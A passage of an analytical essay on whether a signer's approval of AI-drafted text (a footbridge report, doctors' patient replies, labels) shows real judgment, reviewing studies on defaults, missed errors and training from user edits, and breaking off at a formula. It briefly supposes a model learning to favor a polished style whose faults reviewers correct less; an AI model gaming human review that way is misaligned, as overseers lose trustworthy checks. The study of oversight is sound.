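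*Reactive Writers* examined how this happens, using logs of 1,291 sessions from that experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or bullying, roughly quadrupled the odds that the writer's text covered it. Even in the passages people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Part of that link may exist because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so the writer's topic can prompt the suggestion. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical assistant wrote more about harms, while people with the favorable one wrote more about connecting with others.

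In the interviews, one person who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media accepted several suggestions critical of it, explaining that "they weren't wrong". Another said the suggestions had not influenced them, because they had turned some down. *Reactive Writers* proposes that people persuade themselves by accepting a general claim and illustrating it from their own lives, which gives them arguments for it that are their own. An engineer who keeps "the bearing is free to move" might add that it showed no corrosion, and become more confident in the first statement because they wrote the second.

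The change in attitude can outlast the task. *The Effects of Nudges* reports that a single exposure to a default influenced a later choice that had no default, through the changed attitude, but it calls for replications. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversation with an LLM temporarily shifts people's values toward personal concerns. It also describes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. If the effect on the engineer were as brief, they might sincerely endorse a sentence on the day they signed it but no longer endorse it at an inquiry the following year.

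Opinions and values may be easier to shift than judgments about a bearing, but factual judgments can move too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether each set of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. They answered first, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Over 300 rounds, working with the AI also made them more biased. Forming their own view first protected them in about two out of three disagreements.

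Writers may keep text without coming to believe it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) asked people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who relied heavily on an LLM reached different conclusions in their essays from those who wrote alone, and the paper infers that the LLM users' essays failed to convey their real opinions. Jakesch's result suggests that some of these users may instead have changed their minds. Researchers could find out only by asking the writers for their opinions before and after they wrote.

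Asking people whether AI-drafted text feels like theirs would not help establish whether they approve of it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants often found the AI's first draft poor and made only small edits, yet they felt ownership of the result. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people believed their edited version of an LLM's text matched their personal style better than the original, and 58 of 81 wanted to keep working that way when style mattered.

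### Whether it is still the reviewer's judgment

An engineer persuaded by the draft does endorse what it says, and it seems unfair to disqualify a belief because it came from someone else's words. Most of what engineers know about steel came from textbooks, and when a judge changes their mind after reading a clerk's draft, nobody thinks the resulting opinion is any less the judge's.

A sincere belief can depend entirely on what is in the draft. Suppose half the engineers in a group read a report that the bearing is seized, the other half read one that it moves, and each believes what they read. Every signature is honest, and an official who wants to know what the signers believe can rely completely on the signatures. But the engineers approve the false sentence exactly as often as the true one, so the approval ratio for correctness is 1.

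Approval becomes weaker evidence that a sentence is true even if the draft sways the reviewer only some of the time. Judging alone, the engineer would approve 96% of true sentences and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4.8. If seeing the draft led them to approve a third of the sentences they would otherwise have rejected, about as often as the people judging faces gave way, they would approve 97.3% of the true sentences and 46.7% of the false ones, and the ratio would drop to 2.1.

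That is not much better than the 1.63 of an engineer who reads only half the report, and it is harder to detect. A caller could catch an engineer who skipped the sentence, but the persuaded engineer can explain why the bearing moves and will sound sure. For the same reason, questioning signers after they sign shows what they believe now but not what they would have concluded from the bridge itself.

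If the draft persuades the engineer, the official is relying on the AI system's accuracy, and could do that without a signature. This holds even if being persuaded is often an improvement, since nine in ten of the draft's sentences are true and the engineer is sometimes wrong.

The important question seems to be whether the engineer's reasons for keeping a sentence came from the bridge or from the text. If the engineer reads that the crack is on girder four and then sees it there in the photograph, they have learned something from the draft, but they would have rejected the sentence if the photograph had shown otherwise. An engineer who only finds that the sentence sounds right has no more evidence than before.

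An experiment could test whether people keep AI-drafted text because they judged it correct or because it was already there. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) showed people an AI response they had not chosen, presented it as their choice, and asked them to explain in writing why they chose it. Researchers could similarly wait until an engineer had approved a practice inspection report, change which girder it says is cracked, and ask the engineer to justify that sentence. An engineer who had checked the original against the photographs should object. If the engineer defends the new sentence as readily as the old one, they were probably defending whatever the report said.

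## What reviewers do when the AI draft is wrong

Several experiments have used planted errors to test how people review AI work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables each from company reports. With each table came a statement of the company's greenhouse gas emissions for one year and category, "according to the AI", though the researchers had written the statements themselves. Participants faced a forced choice between clicking "correct" and "incorrect". Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and the statement was wrong for four of them.

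### When rejecting a figure takes more work

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they clicked "incorrect". They rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and right. The extra work did not make them less accurate overall. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the others, and accuracy didn't differ in a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and time spent. The paper's abstract mentions only that people accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

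Wrong rejections must have fallen by at least about 5 percentage points, a fairly large drop. Accuracy rose by two percentage points over seven tables, or 0.14 of a table per person. These participants did worse on the four wrong figures, so the whole gain had to come from the three right ones, and 0.14 ÷ 3 is about 5 points.

Some people probably clicked "correct" to avoid typing. Others may have looked for a replacement, found the same figure the AI had given, and withdrawn their objection. Checking like this is a good habit, and a footbridge engineer might pick it up too if required to write a true sentence before deleting a doubtful one. But accuracy gives equal weight to keeping a false sentence and deleting a true one, so a rule that prevents some wrong deletions but leaves more false sentences in place could make the bridge less safe without changing accuracy.

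The type of error mattered more than the extra typing. People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules on what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. To judge one correct figure, people had to know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly.

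From these rates, we can roughly estimate the approval ratio. If the four wrong figures included one of each type (wrong digits, year, category and rule), people approved about 33% of them. Since overall accuracy was about 67%, they must have approved about 67% of the right figures, so the ratio is roughly 2.

A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best. People whose first three figures were all wrong were no more careful afterwards than people whose first three were all right.

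Accuracy did vary with attitudes to AI. Among participants who had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical caught more of the AI's mistakes, rejected more of its correct figures and were more accurate overall. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain this. Their advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 5 percentage points more of both the wrong and the right figures. That raises accuracy by 0.7 points when four figures in seven are wrong, but lowers it by 4 points when one sentence in ten is wrong, as in the footbridge draft.

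### Doctors who sent the faulty reply

Replies to patients are closer to a bridge report, because the doctor's name goes on text that someone else will act on. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation, which Medical Economics describes in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts had serious faults. One contained a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

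Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits, and all but one doctor sent at least one error. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* adds that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and that the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them. Neither account describes how the drafts appeared on screen or whether a doctor could start from a blank reply. But any text the doctors didn't change was sent, so the drafts were in effect opt-out. Biro and colleagues did not compare them with any other arrangement.

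If doctors missed two-thirds of the faults but sent only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts untouched, then in roughly 20% to 30% of cases a doctor edited the draft but still sent the error. So an official who learns that the footbridge engineer edited the report shouldn't conclude that the engineer found what was wrong with it.

Even if the doctors approved every sound draft, the approval ratio was at most 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.67). Yet 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use. With 20 doctors and four faults, the exact rates could easily differ elsewhere, but this result would be very unlikely if the doctors usually caught such errors.

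Doctors sometimes notice a fault in a draft and leave it in. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question went to three doctors. One wrote an answer in a blank box, another edited an AI draft in the same kind of box, and the third could change an AI draft only by giving the AI instructions. In both AI conditions, the drafted text stayed in unless the doctor acted to remove it. The researchers randomized the order of the three conditions for each doctor.

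Doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly, or 23.6%. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the AI's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". That reply may be good advice, but it is poor evidence of what this doctor believes.

The doctors seem to have read what they approved. Judging by the average times, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, enough to read 50 or 60 words once. Editing a draft took them 50 seconds, about as long as the 52 seconds it took to write an answer from scratch. A draft therefore saved time only when the doctor left it unchanged. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) similarly reports that editing AI replies may take doctors longer than writing their own.

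Other doctors did not judge the answers to be worse when drafts were left alone. Without knowing how each answer had been produced, they rated the AI-assisted ones as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the handwritten ones. They rated 14 of the handwritten answers as harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited ones. The handwritten answers averaged only about 90 characters, which probably lowered their scores. Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so we can't tell from their study how many the doctors reviewing the drafts would have caught.

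### Reviewers who caught most of the errors

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports better results from 18 people with clinical training, most of them third- or fourth-year medical students. They marked each medical term in a patient's notes and matched it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. In the second half of the study, the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without suggestions that the software had already placed in the text. Participants accepted each suggestion with a click, and could also change or discard it, so the design was closer to opt-in than the paper's term "pre-populated" implies.

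Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions. When the software had marked the right words but matched them to the wrong concept, the median clinician accepted 17%, so the rate for correct suggestions was about 5.8 times as high. Clinicians were worse at removing marks that should not have been there at all. Those who saw such marks kept 33% of them, about a third of the rate for correct suggestions. Some kept a mark on the word "sister", which isn't a medical concept and which nobody in the other groups had marked.

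Being accurate at the task did not protect clinicians from accepting wrong concepts. One clinician accepted 58% of them after being more accurate than average in the first half of the study, while the one who accepted only 8% had been less accurate than average. Flags showing where the software was unsure had no noticeable effect either. Each group had only three to five people, so one unusual person can change these averages a lot.

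Legal reviewers have done well too. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used AI recommendations to check the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. They caught most of the wrong recommendations and generally did better than the AI alone or people alone. Anthropic's testers, who let through 86% of dangerous commands, also had to approve or refuse each item, so people who must make an explicit decision can check very well or very poorly.

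### When clinicians can start from a blank reply

In hospitals, clinicians often reject the AI's draft. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes how they do this in Epic Systems' records software. The doctor sees the patient's message and the draft, and can click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". If the doctor picks the draft, its text stays in unless the doctor deletes it, but the doctor has already chosen whether to use the draft at all.

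*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a large Dutch hospital, who could choose whether to start from the AI draft. They did so in 58% of cases, but many then discarded it. Only 227 of the 919 replies (25%) matched the draft on at least a tenth of the words. The researchers think some clinicians may have clicked the draft button by accident. In the replies that used the draft, clinicians typically kept about 86% of its words. Use varied widely by specialty, with oncologists starting from the draft 21% of the time and neurologists 95%.

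*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports even lower use of AI drafts among 75 professionals in a New York health system. Overall use was 19.4%, rising from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its instructions to the AI. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in other real-world trials, with edits to nearly every draft.

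These clinicians clearly don't send every draft the software gives them, but none of the figures measure how well they choose. A doctor may reject a draft because it's wrong, too long, or slower to use than typing "yes, that's fine". The Dutch clinicians took about as long when they used a substantial part of the draft (153 seconds) as when they started from a blank reply (157 seconds), so writing their own took little extra time.

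Data from Stanford's hospitals suggest that clinicians filter out some errors when they choose which drafts to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, had an AI model look for errors in 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, and the unused ones 0.69. The model flagged 307 drafts, which averaged a little over three errors each. If the flagged drafts that clinicians used also averaged about that many, clinicians used about 3.5% of the flagged drafts and 9.6% of the unflagged ones, which makes them roughly 2.8 times as likely to use an unflagged draft.

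That ratio is uncertain because the model's detailed labels exactly matched a physician's on only half of 100 test messages. Random labelling mistakes would tend to hide a difference, though, so the true ratio could well be higher.

The choice between draft and blank reply also seems to push people towards taking everything or nothing. Security analysts do much the same with AI drafts of the reports that close incidents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) compared 108 of these reports with their AI drafts. The median report reused 96.7% of the draft, but in about a quarter the figure was below 75%, on a scale where 50% meant that the analyst had rewritten the whole report. Analysts who rejected a draft often discarded its sound parts too. At least some of them had pasted the draft into the report themselves, so having to opt in did not lead them to choose sentence by sentence.

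Tai-Seale and colleagues found that doctors at UC San Diego spent about 22% more time reading messages after they began receiving AI drafts, while the time they spent replying didn't reliably change. Some of that reading clearly led doctors to judge the drafts for themselves. When one draft told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray might be necessary, the doctor replaced this with an explanation of why an x-ray probably wouldn't show much. Replies also stated that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the automatically generated part, unless the doctor deleted that statement.

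### Who corrected the dictated notes

Dictated medical notes are often cited as a success for human review. In *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) credit human review with cutting clinically significant errors in computer-transcribed notes "from 63.6% to 7.8%". These figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and they come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. In that study, people other than the doctors who signed the notes did most of the correcting.

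The 217 notes passed through three stages. Software turned a doctor's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. In the last stage, text stayed in unless the doctor changed or deleted it.

| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
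| After the doctor signed | 21 | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists removed 427 of the 447 errors that were eliminated, or more than 95%. The doctors then roughly halved what was left, which is respectable given that a professional had already missed those errors. They also removed a larger share than Biro's doctors did, perhaps because these doctors were checking a record of what they themselves had said.

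The transcriptionists' whole job was correcting text, while the doctors had patients to see and typically signed about a day after the text came back. Transcriptionists also marked words they couldn't make out with question marks and a blank, for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, which a doctor reading with any care would have seen. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

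Zhou and colleagues did not compare interfaces, and speech recognition has improved greatly since 2016, when the doctors dictated these notes. But their figures are a reason for caution about studies that report only the first draft and the signed version. If a junior engineer corrects an AI-drafted bridge report before the senior engineer signs it, the clean final text is evidence of the junior engineer's work.

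### What the draft leaves out

Most of these studies counted false statements that reviewers left in, but AI drafts can also omit things, which is common in medicine. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that AI-written notes omit relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in a consultation, and that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes are invented. About 17% of the omissions could cause major harm, compared with 44% of the inventions.

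An omission is harder to catch than an error because the reviewer has nothing to look at. The engineer can question the sentence "the bearing is free to move" just by reading it and remembering the bearing. But if the report never mentions a loose handrail, the engineer has to think of the handrail unprompted, or go back through the photographs with a list of everything a report should cover. A person writing from scratch is more likely to check for omissions. One of the eye doctors said that with a blank box, "I always thought 'Am I forgetting something?'" With a draft, the doctors said their effort went into scanning long text for problems. When they edited the draft directly, they made 39 deletions and only 14 additions.

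Levy and colleagues measured the effect on medical terms that the software hadn't suggested, so clinicians had to find them on their own. The median clinician without any suggestions marked 74% of these terms, compared with 58% for the median clinician who had suggestions elsewhere in the text. Between the first and second halves of the study, performance on such terms fell by 12% on average among those who got suggestions and improved by 4% among those who never got any. Those who got suggestions didn't notice the decline, and all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining terms.

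Suppose a bridge has 100 defects and the AI draft mentions 76 of them, matching the 76% of terms that the software's suggestions covered.

| | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, of the 76 in the draft | 68 (89%) | 75 (99%) |
| Reported, of the 24 the draft omits | 18 (74%) | 14 (58%) |
| Total reported | about 85 | about 89 |

With the AI draft, the number of unreported defects falls from 15 to 11, but about ten of those 11 are ones the AI system missed, compared with about six of the 15 that it would have missed without the draft. The engineer's review has become much less useful for catching what the AI system overlooked, even though the final report is better.

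Opt-in and forced-choice designs don't solve the problem of omissions in AI drafts, and the approval ratio doesn't measure it. In the Stanford messages that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the drafts clinicians used were slightly more likely than the unused ones to have some omissions, such as failing to pass on an urgent problem.

AI reviewers also have trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Tiredness or a wish to save effort can't explain that result, so at least part of the difficulty seems to come from the task itself.

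Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-written descriptions of videos for blind viewers. A usable draft sometimes helped them add obvious things it had left out, but most of them kept some subtle false details, such as where objects were. One draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail taken from the video's online description. The editors couldn't see that description, and the video showed only something red. One participant changed the chili sauce to ketchup. That person had noticed the sentence but had no way to check what was in the dish.

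*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that physicians commenting on AI summaries of patients' charts also reported missing information more often than invented information. So people do notice omissions, although the number they reported doesn't show how many they missed. In Biro's results, doctors missed the two kinds of fault at similar rates. Fifteen of the 20 doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed each of the other faults, including the misspelled medication.

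Small gaps may be no harder to see than wrong additions. Doctors signing the dictated notes left 76% of the missing words uncorrected, but they also left in 82% of the wrongly inserted words. A missing word often makes a sentence read oddly, whereas a report missing its paragraph about the handrail still reads well.

### The comparison that is missing

The measured results vary widely, and so do the designs behind them.

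| Study | What happened to AI content | Assigned at random | Faulty content approved | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Forced choice | Extra typing, early errors, bonus | About 33% | About 2 |
| Biro and colleagues | Opt-out, as far as the accounts show | No comparison of interfaces | About 67% | At most 1.5 |
| Levy and colleagues | Closer to opt-in | Presence and quality of suggestions | 17% of wrong concepts, 33% of wrong marks | 5.8 and 3 |
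| Sharma and colleagues | Opt-out, or no draft | Order of conditions | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | Opt-out | Nothing | 51% at the doctor's stage | At most 2 |

This table isn't good evidence for opt-in, even though the design closest to it has the best ratios and an opt-out design has the worst. The studies also differ in their participants, their tasks and the difficulty of the errors, and any of these could explain the gap. Levy's clinicians were matching terms to concepts, while Biro's doctors had to notice that a plausible reply had missed a medical emergency. Sharma and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison, because they kept the questions the same and had every doctor work in every condition. But they compared an opt-out draft with no draft, and they planted no errors.

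No study found so far gives comparable reviewers the same draft with the same errors and changes only the default. Such a study would not be hard to design. Researchers could show doctors a set of AI-written replies, some with planted errors and some missing a necessary warning. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would start with the text already in the reply. The rest would see the same text beside an empty reply and add the sentences they wanted. The researchers would then count the false and true sentences each group sent and the missing warnings each group supplied.

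A study comparing the designs would need far more people than most of these studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong acceptance from 67% to 57%, by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 365 reviews of faulty drafts under each design. If each doctor reviewed four faulty drafts, as in Biro's experiment, each group would need more than 90 doctors. The actual number would be higher, because a doctor who misses one fault is likely to miss others.

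## What others can infer from text that was left in place

The town official can't see which sentences the engineer deleted, corrected or skipped. But the official may know that the AI's sentences were already in the report when the engineer opened it, and that affects how much the official can infer about the engineer's opinion from a sentence that was left in. Similarly, when a hospital asks a family about organ donation, the family has to judge what they can infer about a relative's wishes from the relative's being on the donor register.

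### What relatives make of a donor listing

Lin, Osman and colleagues (2018), in *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices*, asked American and European participants how likely it was that a registered donor had truly wished to donate. In each of three experiments, they randomly varied whether the law was opt-in, opt-out, mandated choice (people must choose) or mandatory donation. Participants inferred a stronger wish under opt-in and mandated choice than under opt-out and mandatory donation, whatever their own country's default.

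These cases were imagined, but real families can refuse donation. Medical Xpress' *Opt-out organ donation register unlikely to increase number of donations* (2018) quotes Magda Osman warning that relatives may veto a donation if they can't tell what the person wanted. In the UK, the law now presumes consent from anyone who has recorded no decision, but donation still needs the family's support. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), which oversees donation there, reports that almost 90% of families agreed last year when they knew their relative had made their wishes clear. When the law only presumed consent, 602 of 1,092 families (55%) did not agree.

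People who register may come from families that favor donation anyway, so the default doesn't explain the whole gap. The families' doubts may also be reasonable, because anyone in the UK can register a yes, and a person who stayed silent passed up an easy way to make their wishes clear. One participant in *If I donate my organs it's a gift*, a study of how people planned to respond to an opt-out law, intended to register to provide "conclusive proof". An engineer who is sure about the bearing can similarly write "I pushed the bearing and it did not move" instead of leaving the AI's version.

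A weaker signal can still be worth having if many more people send it. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) reviews international comparisons, most of which found more organ donation under opt-out laws. In one comparison of 22 countries, donation was 16 to 32% higher. In Chile, donation fell by 29% and more families refused after an opt-out law took effect in 2010, but that comparison ignored other trends. *Opt In?* (Chan, Gupta and Xu, 2026) found that opt-out laws increase donation only where the state enforces them strictly and families have little power to refuse. Nobody in those places has to interpret the dead person's silence, whereas the official has to judge what the engineer meant by leaving the text in.

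Silence is ambiguous under opt-in too, because it's unclear what a missing yes means. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, asked 803 people whether relatives should donate a dead person's organs. In some scenarios that person had seen a box to tick, and in others they'd had to choose between yes and no. About 94% favored donation if the person had registered, in either format. If the person had left the box blank, 38.1% favored donation, compared with 26.7% if the person had chosen "no".

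By analogy, forced choice wouldn't make an approved sentence more convincing than one the engineer had added from a side panel. It would make a missing sentence more informative to anyone who could see the full draft, because the engineer must have rejected it rather than overlooked it.

The default also changes how significant each choice seems. *Nudging to donate organs* describes surveys in which Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012) asked people in the United States, Germany and Austria to compare donation decisions with other acts. Under opt-in, becoming a donor seemed closer to leaving half of one's estate to charity than to leaving 5%. Under opt-out, refusing to donate seemed closer to missing one's child's graduation than to missing a baseball game. People made similar distinctions when they judged donors in other countries. If the same holds for drafts, people will see leaving a sentence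 in an opt-out report as ordinary and deleting one as a deliberate expression of opinion.

### Broccoli, chocolate and explaining away

*When Default Options Explain Away Preferences* (Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, 2025) argues that people are reasoning sensibly about causes when they treat a passive choice as weaker evidence of preference. If the grass is wet and you learn that the sprinkler was on, you have less reason to think it rained. The sprinkler "explains away" the rain. A default can explain away a preference in the same way, but only if it gives people a reason to choose the option even when they don't prefer it.

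To test this, they told 120 American adults about children choosing a snack at school. The children's parents had picked either broccoli or chocolate as a good choice and marked its bowl with a star, but each child could take either. Participants saw one child take the starred snack and another take the other. They judged which snack each child liked more, and whether a little or a lot more. Then they did the same for two new children, with the star on the other bowl. The averages below run from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

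| Snack the child took | Parents had starred that snack | Parents had starred the other snack |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

Participants thought a child who took broccoli liked it a lot if the parents had starred chocolate. If the parents had starred broccoli, participants thought the child liked it only a little more than chocolate, since the child might have been following advice. The star made no reliable difference to the ratings of children who took chocolate, because children need little advice from their parents to eat it. Another 120 people showed the same pattern on a scale from −100 to 100, which left room for the chocolate ratings to rise.

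The star was closer to a recommendation than to a true default, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because every child still had to take a snack. An engineer can sign an AI-drafted sentence without paying attention to it, but no child could end up with broccoli that way. Participants also probably expected the children to like chocolate before seeing them choose, so the high ratings may reflect that expectation more than the choice itself.

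### When the draft explains the sentence

For each sentence in the bridge report, the official can ask how likely the engineer would be to leave it in without believing it. An AI system might write "The deck drainage appears adequate" in almost any report, and the engineer would probably leave it in even without believing it, because it sounds harmless and there is little to gain by changing it. The draft is therefore enough to explain why the sentence is there.

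Suppose the engineer wrote in their own site notes, before the draft existed, that the north bearing is seized. If the report contains the same finding, the official can be fairly sure that the engineer believes it. This resembles the chocolate case, and most of the evidence comes from the notes. The signature adds only some evidence that the engineer hasn't changed their mind.

A sentence that embarrasses the signer seems more informative. Imagine that the AI system compares old photographs and writes, "The previous inspection missed this crack", and that the same engineer did the previous inspection. An engineer who thought this was false would have every reason to delete it. Suppose engineers who read such a sentence keep it 95% of the time if they accept it and 10% of the time if they don't. The approval ratio for belief is then 9.5. But if they read only half of the report, the unread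 sentences stay in regardless, and the ratio becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 1.8

So the embarrassment helps the official very little unless the official also knows that the engineer read the sentence.

Liu and colleagues predict that observers will discount a passive choice less if the chooser distrusts whoever set the default. Observers might therefore be more willing to infer approval when an engineer known to dislike the software keeps its sentences. Distrust makes deference less likely, but a distrustful engineer can still leave sentences in for lack of time.

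### Why the signer kept it

*Nudging to donate organs* examines when a default gives people what they want. It considers three reasons people keep a default: they put off the decision, they are attached to what they already have, or they take the default as expert advice. People who keep it for either of the first two reasons can end up with what they want if they already had a settled preference, had weighed everything that mattered to them, and didn't get the preference from the default. People who take the default as advice can't meet these conditions.

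In a German survey, 84% of people had a positive attitude to organ donation, but only 36% had a donor card. If many of the other supporters had never got round to getting a card, an opt-out law would match their wishes. But the evidence for those wishes would be the survey, not their inaction. The law can't match the wishes of people who have put off deciding, because they don't have any yet.

An engineer who meant to check the girder numbers but ran out of time would probably have accepted most of the sentences if they had checked, because most of them are true. The official can infer that from the AI system's record of accuracy without knowing anything about the engineer. An engineer attached to the existing text may leave in a sentence they definitely disagree with because the report would look thin without it.

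An engineer who treats the draft as expert advice may have no view of their own, or only the one they took from the draft.

### When a training process draws the inference

AI developers can use the same kind of evidence to train their models, because writing and coding tools can record what users do with each draft. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study how to learn from records that contain the request, the AI's draft and the user's final version. They call it an "empty edit" when the user changes nothing, and they compare three basic training methods that treat empty edits very differently.

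| Method | What the model learns to do | Effect of an unchanged draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Reproduce the user's final text | The draft becomes an example to imitate |
| Preference learning | Favor the final text over the draft | None |
| Learning from cost | Write drafts that need few changes | The draft gets a perfect score |

The entry for preference learning follows from its formula. Each record contributes

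log σ(β × [gain of final text − gain of draft])

where a text's gain is the logarithm of how much more probable it has become than under the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the final text and the draft are identical, the difference is always zero. The record then contributes the same amount whatever the model does, so the model can't learn anything from it. The other two methods count the user's silence as approval.

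Misra and colleagues argue that users' edits should be reasonably good because users need the text for their own purposes. They also assume that a user is more likely to improve a draft than to make it worse. That assumption can hold even for a user who reads only one draft in ten. If this user picks drafts at random, the average amount of editing for every kind of draft falls to a tenth of what it would be if they read them all, and the best kind is still edited the least.

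Correction counts become misleading when users scrutinize some kinds of draft less than others. Suppose a plain style produces 10 faulty drafts in 100 and users correct six of them, while a more polished style produces 15 and users correct five. A model that learns to minimize corrections will adopt the polished style. This is plausible, since the writers in Röttger's experiments liked AI drafts less once software had chosen drafts closer to their own positions. Misra and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, so their results don't show how often real people leave faulty text alone.

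Edits can also be misleading training data. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical encounters in which software drafted notes from recorded conversations. Several of them work for or with Abridge, a company that makes such software. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input didn't support. A doctor might add a recent lab result that nobody mentioned in the conversation, and a model trained to reproduce the edited note could learn to make up lab results.

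One proposed remedy is to break each revision into single edits, sort them, and undo those that reflect missing information or personal style before training on the rest. In tests, training on all the edits made models add more unsupported content. Training on the filtered edits largely avoided that and kept much of the improvement.

The filter only examines changes, so a false sentence that no one touched stays in the training text. Doctors in Biro's simulation missed about two-thirds of the planted faults, although Jeong and colleagues describe AI drafts as closely reviewed by clinicians. The filtering tests couldn't reveal this problem because another AI model made the edits. It revised draft hospital summaries until their clinical content matched summaries that clinicians had written, whereas busy doctors don't check every detail against a finished answer.

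### Labels that people only had to check

Datasets for training and testing AI models raise the same difficulty. Paying people to correct a model's labels is often cheaper than paying them to label every item from scratch. But people sometimes keep pre-filled labels that they would not have added themselves, as some of Levy's clinicians did with the word "sister".

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and gets 900 right. The people checking them behave like the careful opt-out engineer, keeping 98% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. They keep 882 right labels and 60 wrong ones, or 942 in all. A developer who counts every kept label as correct would put the model's accuracy at 94.2% instead of 90%. In general,

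share kept = 0.98 × true accuracy + 0.60 × (1 − true accuracy)

| | True accuracy | Share of labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and reviewers | 90% | 94.2% |
| Better model, same reviewers | 95% | 96.1% |
| Original model, hurried reviewers who keep 99% of right labels and 90% of wrong ones | 90% | 98.1% |

Hurrying the reviewers raises the share of labels kept about twice as much as halving the model's errors does. A developer who watched only that share could conclude that the product had improved when the reviewers were just more rushed.

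The inflated labels also distort comparisons between models. After the careful review, 922 of the 1,000 labels are right, assuming the reviewers' corrections were right. A rival model that is right on 93% of items, with errors unrelated to those in the dataset, would match the labels on about 0.93 × 922 = 857 items, a score of 85.7%. The rival is the better model, but it would score 8.5 points lower than the model whose labels the reviewers checked. Real models share some mistakes, which would narrow the gap.

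Opt-in tools can produce the opposite error. The selective engineer in the footbridge example added only 65 of the 100 sentences, although 90 were true. A developer who counted every unused suggestion as wrong would conclude that the model was right 65% of the time. Some of the unused sentences were false, some were true but unnecessary, and the engineer may never have seen others.

### Correcting the count

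If the developer knows how often reviewers keep right and wrong labels, the formula can be reversed to recover the true accuracy:

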